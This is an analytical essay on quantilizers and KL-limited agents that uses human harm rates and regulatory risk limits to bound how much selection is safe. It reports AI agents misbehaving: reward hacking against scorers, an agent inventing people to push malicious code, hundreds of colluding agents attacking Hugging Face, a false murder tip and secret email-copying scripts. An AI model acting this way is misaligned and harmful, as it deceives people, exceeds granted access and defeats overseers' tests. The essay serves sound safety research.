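A language model trained to predict human writing can serve as a rough base distribution. If designers describe a task and repeatedly ask how a good person would do it, the model can write different plans, each about as often as people would. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer this way. The system would sample many plans, score them and return one of the best, much as best-of-N sampling does.

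With a single sample, the system is about as safe as the people it imitates and no more capable. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because hardly anyone can. It may also imitate someone who does harm while thinking of himself as good, since such a person fits the description.

Designers who want a more capable system can ask for "an extremely capable person" or take more samples. Jermyn argues that both weaken the guarantee because they make the system draw on rarer behaviour, which designers have less reason to trust. A model playing a brilliant biologist may invent something useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. With enough samples, it may play a biologist more gifted than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

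In the worst case, asking for a rare ability could itself make harm much more likely. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the ability that the designers ask for, and these people cause all of the harm. Their harm rate is then 1,000 times the average, and a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of their actions could cause harm 10,000 times as often as an average person. Very able people may well be more careful than others, but a designer would need to know the harm rate for that group to be sure, and there are no records from which to measure it if the request describes hypothetical biologists.

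Jermyn concludes that selection adds little to a model of human behaviour, since whatever makes the system more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A reader replied in the comments that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems not based on such a model, rather than to make the model itself safer, and only where the human behaviour is safe and the task needs mild selection. The reply is right about their purpose, but it leaves them a modest role. The same reader thought the greater danger was that the training data might be unsafe, and human harm rates are evidence on that question.

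### Whether a good predictor leaves anything to select

A very accurate model of human behaviour may leave a quantilizer almost no choice of action. If the model assigns a 99.9% probability to an operator closing a certain valve, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth will nearly always close the valve too. A less accurate model would give a wider spread of actions, but much of that spread would come from the model's inaccuracy rather than from variation in human behaviour.

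People leave many good plans untried because they didn't think of them. One way to find such plans could be for the model to predict what the operator would do in slightly different circumstances, such as if she had read her options in a different order or had just thought of a random word. This works less well when the change affects what the right decision is. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket will choose badly if the model imagines a warmer room than the real one.

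Designers can also get a range of behaviour by modelling many people at once. The rates in the earlier records are likewise averages over thousands of pilots or millions of people with clearances. But a model of a whole workforce includes the behaviour of its few spies and saboteurs, which a model of one trusted person probably wouldn't.

A model trained on human behaviour may give a harmful action a one-in-a-million chance because one person in a million would take it, or because the model has too little evidence to rule it out. Records of human behaviour can measure how often people take such actions, but not how much probability the model assigns for lack of evidence.

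### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that seeks reward but must stay close to an imitator of trusted people. They use the KL divergence to measure how far the agent departs from the imitator. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of an action to the imitator's, averaged over the agent's own actions.

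A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so its divergence from that distribution is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 when q is 0.1. A limit on divergence alone is much looser, because all of the divergence can come from one rare action. An agent limited only to a divergence of 2.3 could raise the chance of a one-in-a-billion action to about 13%, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it only to one in 100 million.

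Both kinds of limit are set relative to the imitator, however, which may differ from people in a dangerous direction. Training teaches it to give high probabilities to what people do, but does little to correct the probabilities it gives to things they never do. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action and the imitator gives it one chance in 1,000. The imitator then rates people's real actions only about 0.1% less likely than a perfect model would, and training may do little to correct such a small difference. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take the harmful action one time in 10. Even an error of one in a million per flight would be about 170 times the rate at which pilots crash on purpose.

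Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists in new situations however much data the imitator has. Their idealised imitator considers every explanation of people's behaviour that a computer program could express, and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any explanation that fits the record so far, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. Nothing in the past data distinguishes the two, so the second has less weight only because its program is longer. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first.

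When the new event happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward, even if people would never behave that way. The switch increases divergence only once, by a fixed amount. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, which raises that amount, but provably only extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

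A quantilizer is less exposed to this than an agent with only a divergence limit. If the imitator assigns the inhuman behaviour a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 shows it at most one time in 100,000. The bound still holds, but the one-in-a-million figure depends on how the model generalises, not on the human record.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when a second program judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was capped at either 10 or 20. The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which the second program scored as neutral, and these empty exchanges left room for more exchanges and more reward. Most of the divergence came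 in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted continued silence.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to making some behaviour about 22,000 times more likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the trained one 85% of the time under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

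The only harm in this experiment was rudeness. The systems were too weak to test the theorem directly, and nobody can build the idealised imitator. But the experiment supports the step that matters most for quantilizers, which is that selection can find behaviour that people almost never show but to which an imitator assigns some probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every explanation of people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If these probabilities add up to less than one, the system defers to a person for help with the remaining probability. It does so less often over time. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, no action is more likely under this imitator than among the people themselves, so a quantilizer built on it would again cause at most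 1/q times the human harm. There is currently no practical way to compute such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximations where a catastrophe is possible.

### Agents that also learn from reward

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and whatever earned a high score becomes more likely, so today's agents are not samples of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models were agents trained this way, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictive model. Unlike the 1/q limit, such a penalty doesn't cap how much more likely each action can become, so a harmful action could become far more common than it was in the human text.

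The rates of misconduct in these agents are therefore poor estimates of p for an imitator of people. They would be the right estimates if a designer used one of the agents as the base distribution. A designer might want to do this because the agents are far more capable than a model that only predicts text.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs

On 28 July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, traces the traffic to a computer-security exercise that staff had run 122 times with seven different models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A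 human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (95% upper limit: 7%) |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The test conditions made misconduct more likely than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Some task descriptions contained mistakes that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need such an instruction. These conditions do not fully explain the misconduct, since some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task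 properly. AISI does not yet know how far the agents believed the people they dealt with were real.

The 10 runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. The true share could therefore lie well outside the usual 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

None of the actions in the 122 runs was a catastrophe. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is below about 2.5% per run, which is very weak assurance for a system that will do millions of tasks.

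### About 700 agents in one attack

A larger incident took place at OpenAI earlier that month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes it. Two staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days on the investigation. From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

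Most of the agents whose reasoning METR analysed wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. METR describes one that did not join because it judged the activity malicious. The agents had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but held back because they wrongly expected OpenAI's scoring to include a check on their methods.

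The rate of misconduct depends heavily on which agents we count. Of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, 700 (58%) misbehaved. Those 700 would be 3.5% of all the agents launched if there were 20,000, and 1.4% if there were 50,000. The rate among all launched agents is a better guide to how often an agent given this test ends up attacking a company, because the agents exchanging messages had already found a channel full of advice on cheating.

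Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into as instructed, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these targets. Misuse filters were off, and some agents had enough budget to continue for days. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and describes as highly persistent.

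The investigation was limited because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, no removed detail was important to the conclusions. The investigators also relied on AI agents to read transcripts too long for people, and expect that some errors remain. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, because they were targeting the scoring software. In AISI's most serious case, by contrast, the agent used false identities to try to deceive a software maintainer.

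Neither incident shows whether AI agents inherit the human rate. That would require a comparison with people in the same position, and nobody has given 1,200 security testers impossible tasks, a shared message board and a scoring system they could fool. Some would presumably cheat, but probably far fewer than 700 would break into another company, since they could go to prison for it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs produced such behaviour, which would help to show how much of it agents learned from people and how much from rewards.

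### Newer incidents

Later reports add many cases, but they don't show how often agents cause harm. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The list was made by Manifold Security, which sells AI security. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents, so the list was probably incomplete for the most recent months. It also doesn't count the tasks that agents completed without incident.

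The public cases may be a small part of the total. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating tens of thousands of possible breaches by their agents. If 10,000 of these were real, a list of 59 cases would contain less than 1% of them. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals knew of or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Like surveys about human insiders, this one can't give a rate per task, and Salt Security sells protection.

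The cases vary in seriousness. According to Cross, Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder and submitted a federal form against instructions. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but had never run them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). OpenAI suspects that training meant to make models resist manipulation was the cause and, if so, the harm would have no counterpart in any human record.

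An October experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company, also involved an impossible task. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents received the task with repeated orders never to give up. They probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The account is second-hand, though it fits the pattern in both earlier incidents.

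### What volume does to a low rate

Even a very low harm rate can be too high for AI, because companies can run so many agents. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents continuously, a number consistent with OpenAI's single experiment in July, and each agent spends three days on a task. They complete about 2.4 million tasks a year. If the company will accept one catastrophe in ten years and uses a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the base harm rate must be below about four per billion tasks. Airline pilots crash on purpose at a slightly higher rate, six per billion flights.

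A human record without catastrophes would establish such a rate only if people had done the same work about 730 million times. Testing the agents themselves is no easier, since the 2.5% upper limit from AISI's 122 runs would still allow 60,000 catastrophes a year across 2.4 million tasks.

A public service could be far larger. If 100 million people each gave an agent one task a day, the service would handle 36.5 billion tasks a year. At six catastrophes per billion tasks, an exact imitation of people would cause about 220 catastrophes a year, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause up to 2,200.

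These totals are unrealistic because most tasks, such as booking a hotel, give an agent no means of causing a catastrophe. If only one task in 100,000 involves something dangerous, only 365,000 tasks a year are relevant, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause a catastrophe at most once in about 46 years. Keeping agents away from dangerous systems can therefore improve safety more than a large change in q. But designers can't estimate the number of dangerous tasks by counting only those for which they grant dangerous access, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack obtained access that nobody had given them.

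### A thousand copies of one agent

Expected harm also does not show how failures are distributed. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether they fail independently or all together, but the outcomes differ greatly. The table compares four ways their failures might be related.

| How the failures are related | Chance that any agent fails | Typical number that fail if any do | Expected failures |
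|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| A 1% chance of a shared flaw, which gives each agent a 1 in 100 chance of failing | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Identical, so that all fail or none does | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Independent at first, but all the others follow the first to fail | 9.5% | 1,000 | 95 |

Suppose each agent ran a separate bank. If the agents failed independently, the country would probably lose one bank. If they were identical, any loss would be much less likely, but every bank could close on the same day. Many people would consider that worse than 1,000 bank failures spread over centuries. Those responsible for the agents could therefore set a separate, stricter limit for simultaneous failures, as might be done for the largest chemical accidents.

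Quantilizers have an advantage over maximisers when identical agents face the same situation. Maximisers would all take the same action, but each quantilizer makes a separate random draw, so one may take a harmful action while the others don't. Separate draws don't protect against a shared error in the base distribution, which is the second case in the table. They also don't help if one agent's failure changes the situation that the others face.

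The Hugging Face attack resembled the last row. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in. Only about 20% of agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into the company's files. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may explain why they responded similarly, but they were also reading the same messages and taking assignments from one another. The evidence can't separate these two causes. Human-error analysts adjust for dependence between two operators, but here the dependence was among hundreds of agents.

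In the table, communication raises the expected number of failures from 0.1 to 95. The usual calculation, N × p / q, would be badly wrong here because the harm rate p would come from people or agents working without communicating. Once an agent reads that others have found a way to cheat, its situation has changed, and its harm rate is probably much higher.

### Chains of selected actions

Some disasters, such as a deliberate air crash, take several steps. If a quantilizer selects afresh at each step, the factor of 1/q by which it can raise the risk can multiply. For three unlikely steps, the combined factor can reach (1/q)³, which is 1,000 when q is 0.1, and it can be far larger for longer chains.

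| Unlikely steps in the chain | Largest factor at q = 0.5 | At q = 0.1 | At q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 64 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only steps that people are unlikely to take can add much to the risk of catastrophe. A step that people take nine times in ten can at most become certain, which multiplies the risk by about 1.1. Each unlikely step must also score well when the agent chooses it. That is plausible for skipping safety checks, since each skipped check saves money. It was also true of the agents at OpenAI, because finding other agents, sharing ways to cheat and breaking into another company each seemed to them a useful next step towards passing the test.

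Designers could avoid the multiplication by having the quantilizer choose a complete plan once, before it starts. The factor would then be 1/q for the whole task. But the system would have to predict how each plan would turn out, perhaps several days ahead, and its predictions may be poor.

Alternatively, designers could have the system discard far fewer actions at each step. To keep the overall factor to 10 across 100 choices, q must be 0.977 for each choice, so the system may discard only the worst 2.3% of actions each time. Cohen and colleagues similarly advise developers of language models to limit the total divergence over a whole task rather than the divergence per word. But a total limit did not solve the problem in their experiment. When they made the conversations longer without raising the limit, the silent teacher was silent at least as often.

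Several agents can also complete a chain of steps together. In METR's account, one agent found the first way into Hugging Face, another gained deeper access, and hundreds built on their work. Suppose a disaster takes three steps and people would take each step one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes each step at most one time in 1,000, so a single agent completes all three at most one time in a billion. With 1,000 such agents that cannot communicate, the chance that any of them completes all three is at most one in a million. If they share their progress, so that any of them can take the next step, the chance that at least one takes it is up to 63% at each step, and the chance that they complete all three is up to 25%.

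## The rates side by side and the q each would allow

To set q, a designer needs the human harm rate, p, and the limit, L, on how many catastrophes a year people will accept. The designer needs both even for a single draw, leaving aside chains of actions and copies that fail together. The human records give rates for very different harms, and regulators have published limits for only a few activities.

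### The human records in one table

| Harm | Exposure unit | Rate (95% interval) | Safeguards in force | Likely undercount | Does selection favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot crashes an airliner on purpose | Flight | 6 per billion (2.2–13.1) | Medical checks, usually a second pilot | Up to about threefold | No, if the score includes arrival |
| Insider causes a major release at a reactor | Reactor-year | None seen; below 1.5 per 10,000 | Screening, colleagues, automatic shutdown, containment | Small | No, if the score includes the release |
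| Employee with a clearance starts spying | Person-year | 0.5 per million (0.4–0.6) | Background checks | Unknown, perhaps tenfold | Little |
| Scientist attacks people with a pathogen | Person-year | 2 per million (0.05–11), for a guessed workforce | Laboratory security | Unknown | No |
| Industrial accident kills 20 or more people | Calendar year, worldwide | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | Varied; at Bhopal, hardly any that worked | Small for accidents, large for deaths | Yes, if shortcuts cause it |
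| Operator makes an error in a simulator | Action | 5.9 per 1,000 (5.1–6.8) | None; crews and barriers act afterwards | Small | Yes, for skipped steps |
| Large US company commits securities fraud | Company-year | 10% (7–14%) | Auditors, regulators, courts | Already corrected | Yes |

The rates differ greatly, but much of the difference comes from the units and from what counts as harm. A colleague may correct a simulator error a minute later, and a company-year covers the decisions of many managers, so neither rate is comparable with the others in the table. The figure for industrial accidents isn't a rate per opportunity, because nobody has counted the plants.

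Four of the rows concern a trusted person who decides to do harm, and we can compare their rates per million person-years. If each pilot makes 300 flights a year and each flight has two pilots, six crashes per billion flights is about 0.9 per million pilot-years. The rate is 0.5 per million for spies and 2 per million for scientists who work with pathogens. For insiders at reactors, it is below 0.3 per million, assuming 500 insiders per reactor.

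These figures are surprisingly close, although most of them depend on a guess about the workforce. For screened staff in an occupation with no record, one betrayal per million person-years seems a reasonable first guess. The harm per betrayal varies much more than the rate. Five of the six pilots killed everyone aboard, whereas most spies cause no comparable harm.

A designer who took p from ordinary accident statistics could miss deliberate harm. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that air-crash statistics traditionally leave out intentional acts, which would otherwise be the second-largest category of deaths. If the China Eastern crash is included, four crashes since 2013 may have been deliberate, and they killed 554 people. All other causes killed 1,745 people on Western-built jets from 2012 to 2021.

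### The aviation limit

Under the best-known limit for airliners, manufacturers must show that each catastrophic failure has a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less, though a calculated value of up to 3 in a billion may still pass. The limit comes from the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, and assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is.

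The limit applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the objective for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that, or about one in a billion hours.

None of this covers what pilots do. The guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers consider, and it does not count crew errors as failures. Jenkins and Butterworth (2023) argue that pilot suicide should count as a form of sabotage, which would put it outside the standard. The FAA also considers calculating the probability of crew error infeasible at present. If a warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, manufacturers may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Nuclear analysts do calculate such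 probabilities, though they disagree widely, as described earlier.

An AI pilot would presumably count as one of the aircraft's systems, so the limit could apply to decisions the limit doesn't cover today. If an average flight lasts two hours, pilots crash on purpose about 3 times per billion flight hours. That is the highest rate that could be acceptable for one failure, so a quantilizer based on pilots couldn't favour some of their actions over others.

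The rule against catastrophic single failures could be harder to meet. A lone AI could destroy an aircraft, as a lone pilot can. The FAA treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so a second copy of the same AI would probably not qualify as a backup. A great advantage of the single-failure rule is that nobody needs to know p, because the manufacturer assumes the failure will happen and builds the aircraft to survive it.

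### Nuclear and industrial limits

US safety goals for reactors concern risks to the life and health of individuals and society (NRC, 2000). Engineers usually work with two simpler figures. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* (What is Nuclear) gives these as 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactivity. A designer can check a plant against them without modelling the health effects of a release. The NRC's commissioners told staff to state in the policy that the goals are "goals" and not limits.

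The human record does not show that insiders meet the release goal, even without any selection. The upper limit on the rate at which they cause a major release is 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 15 times the goal. Showing from a clean record alone that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 met the goal would take three million reactor-years in which no insider caused a major release, 150 times the world's experience so far.

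In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people should be regarded as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate.

The figure came from a political decision about the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Inspectors studied the risk from the sites, Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also has little legal force. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in risks that are a concern only because many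 people could die at once. Some safety consultants also criticise how industry uses such figures, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

Trujillo's record of industrial accidents allows a rough comparison of today's operators with the British limit. His power law implies that 43% of accidents with 20 or more deaths kill at least 50, which is about one such accident every 2.6 years worldwide. If the world had 10,000 major sites over that period, the rate was 1 in 26,000 per site-year, and q could be as low as 0.19. If it had only 2,000, the rate was close to the limit, and q could not go below 0.96. Whether a quantilizer could select at all strictly therefore depends on the number of sites, which is uncertain by a factor of five.

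### Why none of these limits suits a general-purpose agent

Regulators wrote each of these limits for one activity with an obvious unit, such as a flight hour, a reactor-year or a year at one industrial site. A general-purpose agent might plan a delivery route, pay invoices and change a factory's software on the same day, so its work has no obvious unit. Nobody can list the hundred or so ways it might cause a disaster, either.

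The limits also allow more catastrophes as an activity grows. Under a limit per unit, call it ℓ, the condition for a quantilizer becomes

q ≥ p / ℓ.

The scale N has dropped out, so an AI that does a thousand times as much work may cause a thousand times as many catastrophes. If the world had 10,000 industrial sites, each exactly at the British limit, it would have two accidents a year that each killed 50 or more people.

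This matters less for reactors, because nobody can build a thousand times as many in a few years. It already matters more in aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. Assuming two hours a flight, airliners now fly about 76 million hours a year, so a type of failure exactly at the limit would cause a crash about every 13 years. If air taxis flew a thousand times as many hours, the limit would allow 76 crashes a year from that one type of failure. The FAA says such a failure should not happen in the entire operational life of an aircraft type, and the limit would no longer achieve that aim at that scale.

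A yearly total for the whole activity avoids this problem, but no regulator has published one for AI agents. Any value of L in the calculation is therefore a judgement about what people would accept.

### Solving for q

Given a yearly total, the smallest permissible q is N × p / L. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the number of commercial flights in 2025 at 38 million in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. If an AI flew them all and crashed deliberately as often as people do, six times per billion flights, it would cause 0.23 such crashes a year.

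The table repeats the calculation for an AI that does 10,000 person-years of work with dangerous pathogens each year, using the rate of 2 attacks per million person-years. It also shows both kinds of work at a thousand times the volume. "None" means no q is large enough, because the formula gives a number above 1.

| Work in a year | Expected catastrophes if the AI imitates people | Smallest q for one a year | For one in 10 years | For one in 100 years |
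|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 million flights | 0.23 | 0.23 | None (2.3) | None (23) |
| 38 billion flights | 230 | None (230) | None (2,300) | None (23,000) |
| 10,000 person-years with pathogens | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | None (2) |
| 10 million person-years with pathogens | 20 | None (20) | None (200) | None (2,000) |

If the limit is one deliberate crash a year, a quantilizer could multiply the current rate by at most 4.3. That limit would be generous, since such crashes now happen about once in four years. If the limit is one crash in ten years, no quantilizer could fly all the world's airliners, but one with q = 0.1 could fly about 1.7 million flights a year, or 4% of the total.

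The pathogen rows count every attack as a catastrophe, although the anthrax letters killed five people. If only one attack in ten killed large numbers, each q in those rows would fall by a factor of ten. An AI that imitated people exactly would still cause two catastrophes a year at the larger volume.

Nobody will operate 38 billion airline flights, but software could plausibly do a thousand times as much laboratory planning as people do now. For that much work to lead to no more than one attack in ten years with q = 0.1, the human rate could be no higher than one per billion person-years. Demonstrating such a rate would take three billion person-years of this work without an attack. "A thousand times as often" here means doing a thousand times as much work, not splitting the same work into smaller choices.

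### How far the uncertainty changes the answer

Some of these rates, but not all, are open to the common objection that human harm rates are uncertain by orders of magnitude, so any q calculated from them is meaningless.

For pilots, the smallest q allowed varies by a factor of six across the 95% interval for the crash rate. It lies between 0.08 and 0.5 if the limit is one crash a year, and between 0.84 and 5 if the limit is one in ten years. The stricter limit therefore rules out strong selection across the whole interval, so a designer can act on the pilot record without knowing the rate precisely.

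The pathogen rate is far less useful because it depends on a single attack. With 10,000 person-years of work and a limit of one attack in ten years, q could be as low as 0.005, or even exact imitation could be too dangerous. The number of people who do such work is also a guess, which adds uncertainty. For insiders at reactors, the record gives only an upper limit.

By contrast, the estimate that fraud occurs at 10% of large companies a year is probably accurate to within a factor of two, but the rate is so high that it leaves little room for selection. Even if investors tolerated a rate of 20%, double today's level, q would have to be at least 0.5.

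### Whether an AI that replaces people adds any risk

The case for allowing some amplification usually begins with the point that an AI may take over flights people would have flown anyway, and those flights already carry a risk. If the AI imitates pilots exactly and the safeguards stay the same, the expected number of deliberate crashes stays at 0.23 a year. That rate exceeds the table's limit of one crash in ten years, but it is also the rate for today's pilots, who would keep flying if the AI were refused.

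So for replacement, it makes more sense to compare total harm with and without the AI. Selection adds at most 0.23 × (1/q − 1) deliberate crashes a year. With q = 0.1, that is about 2.1 crashes, or 200 deaths at the average of 95 per crash. IATA records an average of 198 deaths on board a year from fatal accidents, so in the worst case the AI would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths to break even. If it prevented half, it would break even at a q of 0.18.

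The average of 198 depends on very few events. According to IATA, Air India flight 171 and a PSA Airlines flight accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025. If a pilot crashed the Air India flight on purpose, its 241 deaths on board belong with the deliberate crashes, which leaves fewer lives that an AI could save by avoiding ordinary accidents.

The replacement argument is good in aviation, where passengers' demand limits the number of flights, but weaker where cheap labour creates more work. Suppose an AI takes over 10,000 person-years of pathogen research, and the lower cost leads laboratories to do five times as much. If the AI imitates people exactly, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.1 a year, and four-fifths of that risk is new. Most of the agents in OpenAI's July test replaced nobody, since no company would have hired tens of thousands of people to take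 it.

### Whether the worst case can be ruled out

The full factor of 1/q applies only if the harmful actions score well. Fraud and safety shortcuts often do, but a score that rewards reaching the destination would rank deliberate air crashes at the bottom, so a designer might hope to stay within the limit of one such crash in ten years. If a share s of such crashes falls within the top fraction q, the AI causes 0.23 × s/q a year. With q = 0.1, s must be no more than about 4% to meet the limit.

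The designer could not show this from the record alone. Even if all six crashes would have fallen outside the top tenth, the 95% upper limit on s would be 39%, and it would take nearly 70 crashes with the same result to bring that down to 4%. The designer would have to argue from how the score works. That argument may be convincing if whole flights are scored after they land, but much less so if each action is scored as it happens, because sending a colleague out of the cockpit does not lower the score at the time.

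### Whether designers can remove the harmful examples

Designers can also lower p by deleting harmful behaviour from the training data, but they can delete only the harm that somebody has recognised. This works much better for labelled simulator errors than for company fraud. If investigators detect a third of frauds, deleting those lowers the rate only from 10% to about 7%.

Investigators may miss most deliberate crashes even in the pilot record, which looks ideal for deletion because they study every airliner crash. If they recognise only three deliberate crashes in ten, as one researcher's figures for Britain might suggest, the true rate is 20 per billion flights. Deleting the six known crashes per billion would leave 14, more than twice the rate the designers started from, though they might believe they had reduced it to zero.

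Another option is to copy a safer group of people. In 2025 IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. A designer worried about ordinary accidents could build the AI only on the members' behaviour and start from a rate less than a quarter of the other airlines'. This would be much harder to justify for deliberate crashes, because six events are too few to show which airlines have the lower rate.

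Deletion also does nothing about harmful actions that a model considers possible only because it lacks evidence.

### Whether extra barriers make room for selection

Barriers can lower the harm rate far more than a careful choice of q can. If a second person would have stopped the five pilots who were probably alone at the controls, the rate falls to one per billion flights. An AI that always had such a person beside it could meet the limit of one crash in ten years with a q of 0.38. Without the second person, even exact imitation would exceed that limit.

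This result depends heavily on whether the China Eastern and Air India crashes were deliberate. If both were, three such crashes happened despite the presence of a second person, and the smallest q rises to about 1, which leaves no room to select. The findings of the unfinished investigations in China and India could therefore determine whether this barrier is enough.

A barrier also has to last as long as the AI operates. At Bhopal, managers let several barriers fail or switched them off within a few years, and Europe relaxed its two-person rule for a decade. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing decades-old security and fitness-for-duty requirements with performance-based rules. It says security will remain strong, and it may be right. But reactors went without a catastrophic act of sabotage under the old rules, so a designer relying on that record would need to check whether it still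 applied.

### The temptation to keep lowering q

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at MIRI, raise a different worry in *Embedded Agency*. Designers choose the acceptable level of risk that the formula turns into a q, so they can always accept slightly more risk to get what looks like better performance. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the risk then grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. They think systems that optimise beyond the range where a score is reliable often give little or no warning.

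The pilot rate shows how long such a process could go unnoticed. Suppose an AI flies a million flights a year for one airline. It starts by imitating pilots exactly, and each year its owners halve q because the last year went well. Suppose also that deliberate crashes score well, so the worst case applies.

| Year | q | Expected deliberate crashes that year | Chance of no such crash since the start |
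|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.006 | 99% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.024 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.096 | 83% |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.38 | 47% |

After five years the risk is 16 times what it was, but the owners have probably seen only rising scores. By the seventh year they should expect a crash about every two and a half years. Each step would have seemed reasonable to anyone who judged it by the airline's own record.

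Barings did much the same when it kept sending money to Nick Leeson as his reported profits rose. One bank's conduct doesn't prove AI developers would do the same, but a company competing on performance would have a strong reason to lower q and few visible reasons not to.

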